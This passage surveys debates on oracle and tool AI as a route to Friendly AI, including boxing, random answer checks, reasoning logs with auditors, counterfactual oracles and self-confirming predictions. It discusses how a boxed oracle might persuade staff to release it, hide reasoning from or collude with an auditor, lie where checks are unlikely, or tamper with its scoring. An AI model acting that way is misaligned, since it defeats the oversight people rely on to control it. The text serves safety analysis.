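The opponent accepted the stepping-stone argument only to the extent that an oracle would help, and he did not see how one could help to specify morality. He imagined that people already had a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and asked what question they would put to it to build a Friendly AI. Such a device would be more powerful than any real oracle and could settle many mathematical questions, including the Riemann Hypothesis. As with the proof checker, people would still first have to define "a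 good future" precisely. But a halting oracle has no information about people, whereas an oracle that had read the world's literature might help them work out what to ask.

Someone else suggested that an oracle could help more indirectly. A safe oracle might require only some of the breakthroughs needed for a Friendly AI, and could solve problems such as protein folding. Its builders could use the resulting money and prestige to hire the best researchers. The opponent thought this barely possible, and warned that a slightly different version of the same system could destroy the universe. A reader complained that he had not supported this claim well enough.

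In January 2012, a commenter on another LessWrong discussion, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (2012), likewise thought that an oracle's safety mattered mainly if people planned to ask it how to stop an unfriendly AI or build a Friendly one.

### When the detour pays

The 2011 disagreement comes down to three probabilities. Let p be the chance that a team succeeds if it tries to build a Friendly AI directly. Let q be the chance that building and questioning an oracle first ends in disaster. If it does not, let p′ be the team's chance of then building a Friendly AI with the oracle's help. The detour gives the team a better chance of success when

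(1 − q) × p′ > p

or, equivalently, when q is less than 1 − p/p′.

In an invented example, if the team has a 30% chance of succeeding directly and a 60% chance with the oracle's help, the detour is worthwhile as long as q is below 50%. If its chances are 80% and 85%, q must be below about 5.9%. An oracle is therefore most attractive to a team that would probably fail without it. If the oracle does not help, p′ equals p and any risk makes the detour a mistake, which is why the opponent insisted on knowing how it would help.

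The argument from unknown unknowns is incomplete. In the formula, they increase q but also reduce p, because a team that builds a Friendly AI directly can overlook something too. A team that considers only the increase in q will be too reluctant to use an oracle, and so will an overconfident team. If a team believes its chance of succeeding directly is 80% when it is really 30%, it may reject an oracle that would have doubled its chance.

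Delay makes the detour less attractive. If it takes two years, and each year there is a 10% chance that a competitor launches a dangerous agent, the team has an 81% chance of finishing without such a launch. That lowers the 60% chance to about 49%, and the maximum acceptable q from 50% to about 38%. The 85% chance falls to about 69%, so the more capable team should build its Friendly AI directly even if the oracle is perfectly safe.

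### Why a proof of safety cannot make the risk negligible

A team might hope to make q tiny by proving that its oracle is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why people should not take the resulting figure at face value. All three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their main example was the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. When a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

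P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team claims its oracle has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. There is a 1% chance that the argument for this claim is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 10%. The first part of the formula contributes about 0.000001 and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the overall risk is about one in a thousand. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total. To get the risk well below one in a thousand, the team would have to make the argument more reliable or limit the damage if the argument is wrong.

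A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These fields are very different from AI safety proofs, so the figures give only a rough idea of how often careful people make mistakes.

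The accelerator example is closer to the oracle case. Physicists had estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the risk they had estimated. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. So experts can miss an important flaw for years, but a flawed argument that something is safe does not mean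 that it is dangerous.

Ord and colleagues distinguished mistakes in theories, models and calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An automatic proof checker mainly protects against errors in calculation. It would not detect that a team had left out an important physical effect of its hardware, or had based its definition of safety on a mistaken theory. To use invented numbers, if the theory has a 98% chance of being adequate, the model 95%, and the proof a 99.99% chance of containing no errors, the argument has about a 7% chance of being flawed. A perfect checker would reduce that chance by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

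Critics of this reasoning fear that it would forbid almost everything. When people applied the argument from unknown unknowns to the Large Hadron Collider, Physics World called it a fallacy and compared it to Chicken Little's claim that the sky is falling. Ord and colleagues discussed the similar case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to happen, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the possible losses cancel out. An oracle is different because people have described several ways it could do harm, such as manipulating its readers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing catastrophic risks, also notes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny.

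A better objection is that nobody has measured the chance of a disaster if the safety argument fails, so the resulting floor on the risk looks more precise than it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that risk managers often have to use rough, disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing also has consequences. Ord and colleagues applied the same doubt to their own method. If a report claims a one-in-a-billion risk and their method raises it to one in a million, even a 90% chance that the method is wrong leaves the risk at about one in ten million. This is a reason to distrust very small estimates, but it is not enough to determine the true risk.

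Using several independent safety arguments can reduce the risk that remains because any one of them might be flawed. If an oracle has three safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If the safeguards all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Ord and colleagues praised a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments in this way. Its arguments were that any black holes would quickly decay, that any stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

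A flaw in the safety argument may be more dangerous for an oracle than for a particle collider, because an agentic oracle with a bad goal could look for the flaw and use it. A non-agentic oracle, like a collider, would not do this, so a flaw in its safety argument might never matter. With an agentic oracle, the chance of disaster if the argument fails might be close to 100% instead of 10%, and a 7% chance of a flaw would then make q about 7%. The team with a 30% chance of succeeding directly should still build the oracle first, but the team with an 80% chance should not.

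## 2011 to 2014: is an accurate oracle easier to build than a friendly agent?

The case for building an oracle first is stronger if an oracle is easier to make safe than an agent. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason in 2011 to think it is. He argued that people who agree on almost nothing else would want much the same thing from an oracle. In his example, Hitler and Gandhi would give a powerful AI conflicting instructions about what to do with the world, but both would tell an oracle to stay in its box and give accurate answers. An instruction that suits both men cannot contain much about what either values, so builders may be able to write it without first solving value specification, as condition 1 requires.

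A critic replied that both men would also have accepted "obey my commands", which is no more specific. Armstrong answered that this describes a genie, but that a safe genie would have to follow the intention behind a command and extend it sensibly to unusual cases. He thought that a safe genie, unlike a safe oracle, would have to be friendly, though he called this a judgement.

Other readers pointed out that the agreement covers only a person's own oracle. Each man would want the other's oracle to refuse questions about deadly germs or seizing power. An oracle that answers such questions accurately is working as intended but can still be put to terrible use. It can also do harm when the questioner means well. One reader imagined someone asking how to reduce the number of future human deaths as much as possible and getting back a gene to insert into human DNA. A gene that made everyone sterile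 would satisfy the request by preventing births, and therefore later deaths.

The two men also disagree again once they use their oracles to help build agents, because they still want different agents. Armstrong's argument therefore lets builders postpone the question of values until the oracle exists. He thought the delay was worthwhile because he doubted that anyone could design a Friendly AI in time without help, and because people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them.

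### What accuracy requires

Armstrong developed the idea with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in *Thinking inside the box*, which *Minds and Machines* published in June 2012. They recognised that even accuracy depends on human concepts. If a doctor asks whether a drug will help her patients, an oracle might be perfectly accurate if it listed the position of every molecule in their bodies or just said "possibly". Armstrong described the goal as answers that are informative and mostly accurate. To give such answers, an oracle needs some idea of what the doctor wants to know and which errors would matter to her. The three researchers nevertheless considered this problem much easier than friendliness.

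Forecasting gives some support for that view, because people can write part of the goal as a formula. Suppose an oracle gives a probability for an event and then receives a score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it believes that a patient has a 70% chance of recovering and reports 70%, its expected score is

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61.

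If it reports 90% instead, its expected score falls to about −0.76, and if it reports 50%, to about −0.69, so it does best by reporting the probability it believes. The score doesn't depend on whether recovery is good. People still have to define "recovering", but they can settle most disputes by examining the patient. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good future, and people would have to score an answer about the design of a Friendly AI before seeing how the future turns out.

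Armstrong and his co-authors also saw that an oracle with fully friendly motives would not need to be restricted to answering questions. Builders who could give an oracle such motives could most likely give them to an agent too. An oracle is therefore most useful if builders can make a system that is safe enough to question but not safe enough to release. The authors hoped that this middle ground would include a simple version of friendly AI that people could check.

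A LessWrong reader gave a reason to keep the restriction even when builders think they have solved friendliness. He could give his 12-year-old brother good advice without understanding him perfectly. If his father became vastly more intelligent, he would rather listen warily to his father's advice than give him complete power over his life. Another reader objected that an AI might fully understand that people get bored and still not regard boredom as bad, or might treat boredom as a fault and alter people to enjoy endless repetition. An adviser with this defect would at least have to persuade someone before it could alter anyone.

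For the same reason, *Thinking inside the box* favoured answers that people can check and whose consequences they can reverse. A doctor who tries an oracle's drug on ten volunteers can stop the trial, but nobody can recall a genetically engineered mosquito once it has bred in the wild. The stepping-stone plan ends with the kind of answer the authors wanted to avoid, because switching on a powerful agent may be even harder to reverse than releasing the mosquito.

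The paper proposed controls such as physical isolation, limits on the oracle's information, regular resets, comparisons between several oracles, and attempts to shape the oracle's motives. It concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs", although people could still fall into traps, succumb to social engineering or become dependent on the machine.

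It makes sense to call an oracle "strictly safer" than the same AI without restrictions, because people can always add further precautions. But building oracles may not make the world safer, since a reputation for safety could lead more groups to build them. If ten groups built oracles when only two would have built agents, each oracle would have to be less than a fifth as dangerous as an agent to reduce the expected number of disasters.

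### Checking a random sample

Another idea in the paper was to check some of the oracle's answers at random. If the oracle gives a wrong answer with probability r, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is

(1 − r)^n.

For r = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. Staff who check 1,000 answers and find no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Checking 10,000 answers without finding an error would lower the limit to about 0.03%.

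The calculation gives useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, which are likely to appear across many questions, but much weaker evidence about a system that errs only on the one question that matters. Suppose a laboratory asks 100,000 questions and gets a single false answer, to the question about how to build a Friendly AI. The error rate is 0.001%, well below the staff's calculated limit, and a random check of 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including the false one. The staff would build a dangerous agent even though their statistics were correct.

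Even the 1% may be too high. The staff can only sample from answers they know how to check, so if they don't know how to check the design of a Friendly AI, they will never catch the false answer. If they do know how, they should check that answer directly instead of relying on a random sample.

Random checks might still deter an agentic oracle from lying if it cannot predict which answers the staff will examine. If they check one answer in 100, lying has a negative expected value whenever the penalty for a detected lie is more than 99 times the gain from an undetected one. The staff may be able to impose such a penalty for a small deception. But a lie that gets a dangerous agent built could bring the oracle an enormous gain and might leave the staff unable to punish it afterwards.

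### Oracles with goals and without them

These worries about lying apply to an oracle that has goals. Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, asked whether an oracle could do without them. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He separated "true" oracular AIs, which pursue goals, from what he called oracular non-AIs, which have no goal-seeking parts and work more like an extremely capable calculator. He divided the goalless systems into three types:

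- An advisor takes in data about the world and works out what people ought to do.
- A question-answerer takes in data together with a particular question and computes the answer.
- A predictor takes in data and gives probabilities for the data that might come next.

Muehlhauser considered goal-driven oracles FAI-complete, much as Yudkowsky had in 2008. He thought the same of advisors, even though they have no goals. According to the summary on LessWrong, question-answerers are hard to distinguish from advisors, and it is hard to ensure that their answers are safe. Predictors might behave as if they had goals, or might influence people through their predictions.

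One reader explained why the types are hard to keep apart. A user can turn a question-answerer into an advisor by asking "What should I do?" A user can also ask what Cthulhu, a monstrous god from horror fiction, would do. To answer well, the machine must work out the plans of a being with goals, even though it has none itself. So even if builders leave goals out of the machine, users may put them back in through their questions.

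The claim that every goal-driven oracle is FAI-complete is closer than it seems to the view that accuracy is much easier than friendliness, because the two use different standards. Muehlhauser was asking what would make a goal-driven oracle safe, while Armstrong and his co-authors thought that an imperfect oracle with several layers of precautions might be safer than an unrestricted AI. Calling such an oracle FAI-complete isn't enough to rule out their proposal. Muehlhauser would also have to show that the precautions fail when someone uses the oracle for something as consequential as designing an agent.

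In the discussion of the taxonomy, another reader suggested that the oracle log every step of its reasoning, and that a separate program, the auditor, summarise the log and answer questions about it. An opponent imagined asking such an oracle for a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The log would cover every design the oracle had considered and be far too long for people to check. A simple auditor might miss reasoning that looked like an innocent search for the bacon microbe but led to one that took over the world, while an auditor clever enough to notice might cooperate with the oracle.

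The first reader answered that the oracle would need extra computation to work out how to fool the auditor, and that this would show up in its electricity use and in the log. He also suggested using several auditors that worked in different ways. A plan to hide something has to exist before the oracle can hide it, so relying on the log is a reasonable defence if it captures all of the oracle's reasoning from the beginning, but the defence fails if some of that reasoning goes unrecorded.

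### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky (2012) assessed the Singularity Institute for GiveWell and decided not to recommend it to donors, partly because it seemed to ignore the difference between tools and agents. He complained that even *Thinking inside the box* assumed an oracle was an agent trapped in a box. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, accepted that the institute had not addressed the tool argument clearly in writing.

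Karnofsky stressed that a tool, which displays its best plan instead of carrying it out, is neither trapped nor friendly, because it has no desires to restrain or make benevolent. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a machine asked how to prevent human suffering, which might come up with both killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the machine is a tool, the user sees both plans and can reject the first.

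He expected such a tool to be possible because intelligence seemed to him to consist of listing possible actions and scoring them before acting, although he was not highly confident of this. If programmers can separate the scoring from the action, they can instruct the system to display the results instead of acting on them. Some routes to powerful AI might not allow this separation, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding how it works. But he thought most of these routes would also prevent programmers from installing a Friendly goal.

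In Karnofsky's version of the stepping-stone plan, a tool with general intelligence could help so much with Friendly AI that it would make all earlier theory on the subject irrelevant. Researchers could inspect its reasoning and predictions without fearing deliberate deception. They could also test a goal before giving it to an agent. If they proposed minimising reported pain, for instance, the tool might show that the best plan was to stop people from making reports, and the researchers would learn that the goal was bad before anyone got hurt.

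Experiments mattered to Karnofsky because he had very little faith in theory alone and thought complex plans usually fail when people get no feedback along the way. Even if a team had designed what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The team might have formalised its values wrongly, the values themselves might be catastrophic in unforeseen ways, or the agent might have a flawed model of the world that caused no trouble until it had changed its surroundings.

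If Karnofsky's estimate is right, the direct route has less than a 10% chance of success. A tool that raised the chance to, say, 50% would be worth building even if it had almost an 80% chance of causing a disaster first. Yudkowsky did not accept the estimate. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He argued that the human mind is complicated but finite, and said he would feel fairly relaxed if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses.

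Karnofsky also answered two objections he had heard. Some thought that a powerful AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He suggested that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements, or stop at a set level of intelligence, and become a better tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and tell people what else would be useful to collect. Operators could let it gather some kinds of data automatically once they had seen many harmless requests.

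### What it takes to show someone a plan

Yudkowsky mainly objected that describing a tool in English hid the difficult parts. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the result of every possible action, picks the action with the highest score and reports it. Yudkowsky found four components in it that nobody knew how to build: the parts that would understand the user's wishes, model the world, search for a plan and explain the plan to the user.

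The search cannot consider every action. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. People can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves will do, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that surpassed human planners would have to do original research of this kind and write its own programs. Its results would then depend on its search methods as well as on the user's wishes.

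He also worried that people might not be able to follow a tool's explanation. The full reason for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may not be able to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen answers on trust, users would ask for plans they could understand, and the builders would then have to make understanding part of the goal.

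Yudkowsky argued that this brings back the problems the tool was supposed to avoid. In an example he borrowed from a reader called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon, and in despair he ends his own life. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If builders reward the machine for good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, it may tell users something false that leads them to an outcome it scores highly. If builders reward it for making users happy, it may persuade them to take drugs.

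Karnofsky replied in a comment that described a tool version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy by Hutter's formula, print it by a fixed method, and answer questions about the policy's effects by another fixed method. Neither method would optimize its wording to influence the reader. Researchers would examine the policy, adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. After many successful rounds, they might begin to automate the process. He thought this would work better than developing a theory of friendliness before anyone had a working AI to experiment on.

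Yudkowsky answered that AIXI cannot accept the kind of goal Karnofsky wanted to give it. AIXI predicts its inputs by combining a vast number of programs, each of which may represent the world differently. One might use atoms and another quantum fields, and people have no general way to find the patient in all of them. They can therefore tell AIXI to make its camera show a healthy patient, but not to make the patient healthy. Yudkowsky said it was an unsolved problem how to give a system a goal about the outside world while leaving it free to change how it represents that world. He had not found a solution even for a toy universe with unlimited computing power.

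He also doubted that a fixed printing method could explain a superhuman plan. The two men's concerns conflict here. A fixed display keeps the tool from choosing words that manipulate the reader, but the reader may not understand what it shows. A system that searches for the explanation people are most likely to understand is choosing its outputs for their effects on people, which makes it agentic. A fixed display is probably enough to explain an error in a proof, but not the complete design of a Friendly AI.

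Planning can also be harmful with a fixed display, because the best plan may owe its score to a side effect that the display doesn't show. This can happen without any intent, just as a route planner can send a lorry under a low bridge because it lacks information about the bridge's height.

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design. He argued that people would still need to study Friendly AI, because specifying the tool's goal and finding the ways it could go wrong would take nearly the same skills as building a friendly agent. If he was right, the builders of Karnofsky's tool would not have to manage self-modification but would still have to do most of the other work.

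### Bostrom's verdict in 2014

Bostrom returned to the question in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 15* records, he treated tools as a fourth "caste" of AI besides oracles, genies and sovereigns. He saw advantages in oracles. Builders can fully box them, and an oracle doesn't need to understand human intentions as well as a genie or a sovereign does. For yes-or-no questions, builders don't even have to define what makes an answer informative. Bostrom also thought people could get some use out of an oracle they did not trust, by asking for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, or by comparing the answers of several oracles.

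He weighed this against the power that an oracle gives whoever controls it. A perfectly reliable oracle could let its operator gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and would offer little protection if the operator used it foolishly. Armstrong's readers had raised this problem when discussing Hitler's oracle.

Bostrom was less convinced by tools. He agreed that ordinary software is safe partly because it isn't an agent, but he expected a superintelligence to rely on powerful searches, which can find solutions nobody intended. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signal from nearby computers. Nobody had given the search a goal of using nearby computers, but it kept this design because it passed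 the test.

A more powerful search might find plans that meet the user's criterion in a dangerous way. It might also plan the search process itself and find that more hardware would improve it. Bostrom therefore suggested that it may be better to build an agent on purpose than to let agent-like behaviour appear by accident inside a tool. People who build an agent on purpose at least know to choose its goals carefully. His suggestion weakens the case for tools but does little for condition 1, since these builders must also solve value specification.

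### How long before someone builds an agent?

In early 2012 Armstrong and Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, discussed how much time a laboratory would have to use a safe and useful oracle once it had built one. Wei Dai thought it was a short step from an oracle to an unfriendly agent but a long way to a Friendly one, because someone would still have to solve ethics and he could not see how the oracle would help. He thought promoting oracles was dangerous unless the builders could work in secret and keep the secret.

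In Karnofsky's sketch of a tool, the last line of the program is an instruction to report the best action. In principle, an engineer could turn the tool into an agent by replacing only that line with an instruction to carry the action out.

Armstrong explained that he wanted groups already likely to build a powerful AI to make it an oracle first, and that he was not encouraging anyone else to build one. People would then know that superintelligence was possible while they were still alive to act on it. They might take safety more seriously, and they could do experiments, whereas a team that builds a Friendly AI directly has to get the theory right without experiments.

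Wei Dai asked Armstrong how long he expected this period to last. Dai said that knowledge of how to build oracles might spread slowly if the first project was military, but noted that armed forces seemed no better than others at protecting their computer networks. Armstrong gave no figure, but he expected oracles to help most if AI improved at a moderate speed. If it improved very fast, there would be no time for experiments, and if it improved slowly, people would have moved on from oracles before AI became dangerous.

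Wei Dai still preferred that researchers decide which experiments they needed and build limited systems to run them, because an oracle that could answer almost anything seemed unnecessarily dangerous. He also thought it might be better to persuade those groups not to build a general AI at all. Another participant feared that safety guidelines for oracles would make developers harder to persuade, because they could follow the guidelines and consider the problem solved. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, getting developers to admit that there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle.

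An invented example shows how much an oracle might have to speed up the design of a Friendly AI. Suppose that, without an oracle, a careful team needs five years to design a Friendly AI and its rivals need three years to build a dangerous agent. If the team builds an oracle whose design leaks after a year, and the rivals take three months to turn it into an agent, they finish in 15 months instead of 36. An oracle that doubled the team's speed would cut its time from 60 months to 30, so the team would finish 15 months after its rivals, compared with 24 months without the oracle. To finish first, the team would need an oracle that made its work more than four times as fast, or a way to keep the design secret for longer.

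Karnofsky thought that this kind of race counted just as much against the direct route. He argued that a programmer who releases an agent to gain power is already ignoring ordinary caution, and would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures would give a team more time whether or not it built an oracle first.

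## 2017 to 2020: oracles with no reason to manipulate their readers

An oracle can earn a reward for accuracy by finding out what is going to happen, or by giving an answer that leads people to make it happen. Viliam_Bur's imaginary patient, for example, despaired at a forecast of his death and made it come true. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) lists two related dangers that Bostrom had noticed. An oracle might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, or change the world so that questions about it become easier to answer.

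Most of the controls from 2012 limit what such an oracle can do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried instead to remove its motive to manipulate readers. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the largest possible reward by escaping from its box, and has at least one possible answer, called e, that would persuade people to release it. The box works perfectly, so the oracle can act only through its answers. An ordinary oracle would then answer e. They reasoned that a design that is safe in this case should also be safe in easier ones. Armstrong's announcement of an earlier version, *Oracle paper*, compared the task to cryptography: Alice wants answers from her oracle without giving key information to an eavesdropper called Eve.

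### The counterfactual oracle

If the staff always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would have no motive to manipulate them, but it would have no motive to answer well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only when a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it. They wrote E for the erasure, F for the quantity the user asks about and o for the oracle's output. I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

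R = I_E × S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards the oracle most for reporting what it really expects. Builders can use the logarithmic score for probabilities and the negative squared error, −(F − o)², for a number such as a price.

Suppose an investor wants to know a company's share price in three months, the chance of an erasure is 1%, and the score is 1,000 minus the squared error. One episode goes like this:

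1. The staff state the question exactly, including the day and the data feed that will settle it.
2. The oracle computes an answer and stores it in sealed memory, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer.
4. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no erasure. The staff shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. In the remaining case nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and gives the oracle its score.

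If nobody reads the answer, let the price be equally likely to end at £90 or £110. An answer of £100 is then £10 out either way and scores 900. Suppose also that publishing £150 would start a buying frenzy that took the price to exactly £150, while publishing £100 would change nothing. An ordinary oracle, which gets its score after people have read the answer, would earn 1,000 for £150 and 900 for £100, so it does better by starting the frenzy. The counterfactual oracle's expected rewards are

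£100: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 900 = 9

£150: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,600) = −16.

The frenzy can happen only when the reward is already fixed at zero, so the oracle gains nothing from it. The oracle also gains nothing from e. If people read e and release the machine, the episode has already ended, and if an erasure happens, e is a bad forecast. The oracle therefore reports the expected value of F given E, which cannot depend on o because nobody reads o when E happens.

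A smaller chance of erasure doesn't change which answer is best, since it shrinks every expected reward in the same proportion. But it slows learning. A system that needs 5,000 scored answers would need about 500,000 questions at a 1% chance of erasure.

The argument holds only if the oracle cannot predict or influence the random device, cannot tamper with the scoring system, and optimizes only for the current episode. The staff must also go without an answer after an erasure, because if they put the same question to a second oracle, the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

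People can only ask questions whose answers somebody will be able to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people would test the treatment even when the answer is erased before anyone reads it. The quality of the answers people read therefore depends on how well the system scores the erased answers.

### An engineer's version

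Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, engineers compare a system's output with a correct answer, called a label, and adjust the system to reduce the difference. The erased episodes are used for training, and all the others are normal use. The oracle must have no influence on the labels, and it must keep learning so that it can adapt when the world changes.

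In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, Paul Christiano had explained why the random choice of episodes matters. A system may behave well on its training data and badly elsewhere. But if any case might be used for training, and the engineers decide which ones only after the system has answered, the system cannot behave differently in the two kinds of case.

Dai nevertheless thought it wrong or misleading to call the design safe. The reward removes the motive to manipulate only if training produces a machine that pursues that reward. In the comments, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a machine might get a perfect score by tampering with the physical device that computes it. Dai expected this risk to be much smaller if the device only compared two stored values. But he recognised that a machine that minimises its true error and one that minimises the recorded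 error would behave identically in every episode without tampering, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them train.

Training might also produce a machine that aims to do well in later episodes, and such a machine could use today's answer to make tomorrow's questions easier. One commenter described a training method with this effect, in which engineers scramble all the machine's settings when it fails and leave them alone when it succeeds. Settings that make future success more likely will last longest, even though nobody has rewarded the machine for planning ahead. Dai replied that the usual method, gradient descent, makes small changes that reduce the error in the current episode, so it should discourage such planning. The commenter agreed. Another participant still thought training could produce far-sighted machines if they happened to be simpler or easier to find.

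Other problems on Dai's list would remain even if the training worked. If a hostile AI or government is going to take control of the scoring system, an oracle that correctly predicts this will give whatever answers the new controller rewards. A commenter added that an erasure hides one oracle's answer but not the answers of other people's oracles. If several firms run oracles for the stock market and their erasures happen at different times, each oracle learns from prices that the others have influenced. The firms could avoid this by sharing one random device, but they would have to cooperate.

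### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a counterfactual oracle that works perfectly predicts only what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hid the prediction, a company made its normal profit. If investors and customers saw the prediction, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted amount. The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, but the company made 7.8 when that prediction was published. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

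That figure is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people read it and react. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of forecasts that influence their own outcomes. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. Traffic and crime forecasts have similar effects. According to a later survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the problem arises whenever a model makes predictions about people.

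Suppose a regulator publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 20%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it is 20% or more, so many of them withdraw their savings that the chance rises to 98%. Exactly two estimates are still correct after people have read them, 5% and 98%. With the logarithmic score, the expected scores are

5%: 0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20

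98%: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10.

Either estimate, 98% or 5%, is accurate once depositors have reacted to it. Because an almost certain failure is easier to predict than a small risk, an oracle that maximises its score publishes 98% and ruins a sound bank. A counterfactual oracle publishes 5% if that is the bank's chance of failing when no estimate appears.

Some situations have no self-confirming prediction. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A traffic app might face this problem if drivers avoid any road where it predicts a jam and crowd onto the others. If engineers keep retraining the app on the latest results, it will alternate between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road, and be wrong each time.

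Their example of a biased coin shows that the best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate. In it, the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is self-confirming, since it makes the chance 75%. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower expected squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, although the chance of heads is then only about 77%. Exaggerating makes heads more likely and the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected error more than the inaccuracy raises it. A proper scoring rule can therefore stop rewarding honesty when the forecast affects the outcome.

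The result also depends on how engineers train the system. If they start the coin forecaster at 70% and retrain it after each round, it moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always reaches a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the strength of the world's reaction is less than γ/β, where γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error measure curves and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. The bank does not meet this condition, because a tiny change in the estimate around 20% starts a panic. Retraining stays at 5% if it begins there, but goes to 98% if it begins at 30%.

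In the discussion of Armstrong's question contest, a participant made a related defence of ordinary training. He argued that engineers gather data and then look for the settings that would have predicted it best, but never search for settings that would make the world more predictable. He accepted that this process ends at a self-confirming prediction, but asked why that was bad. This hardly matters in the coin example, but in the bank example the starting point determines whether people keep their savings.

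However, engineers may not want to stop at a stable prediction. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) noted in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can perform far worse than the best available one, and developed methods for finding the best one directly. A bank that wants fewer bad loans may welcome these methods. But when an oracle has great influence over its readers, searching directly for the lowest error leads to the forecast of 98%.

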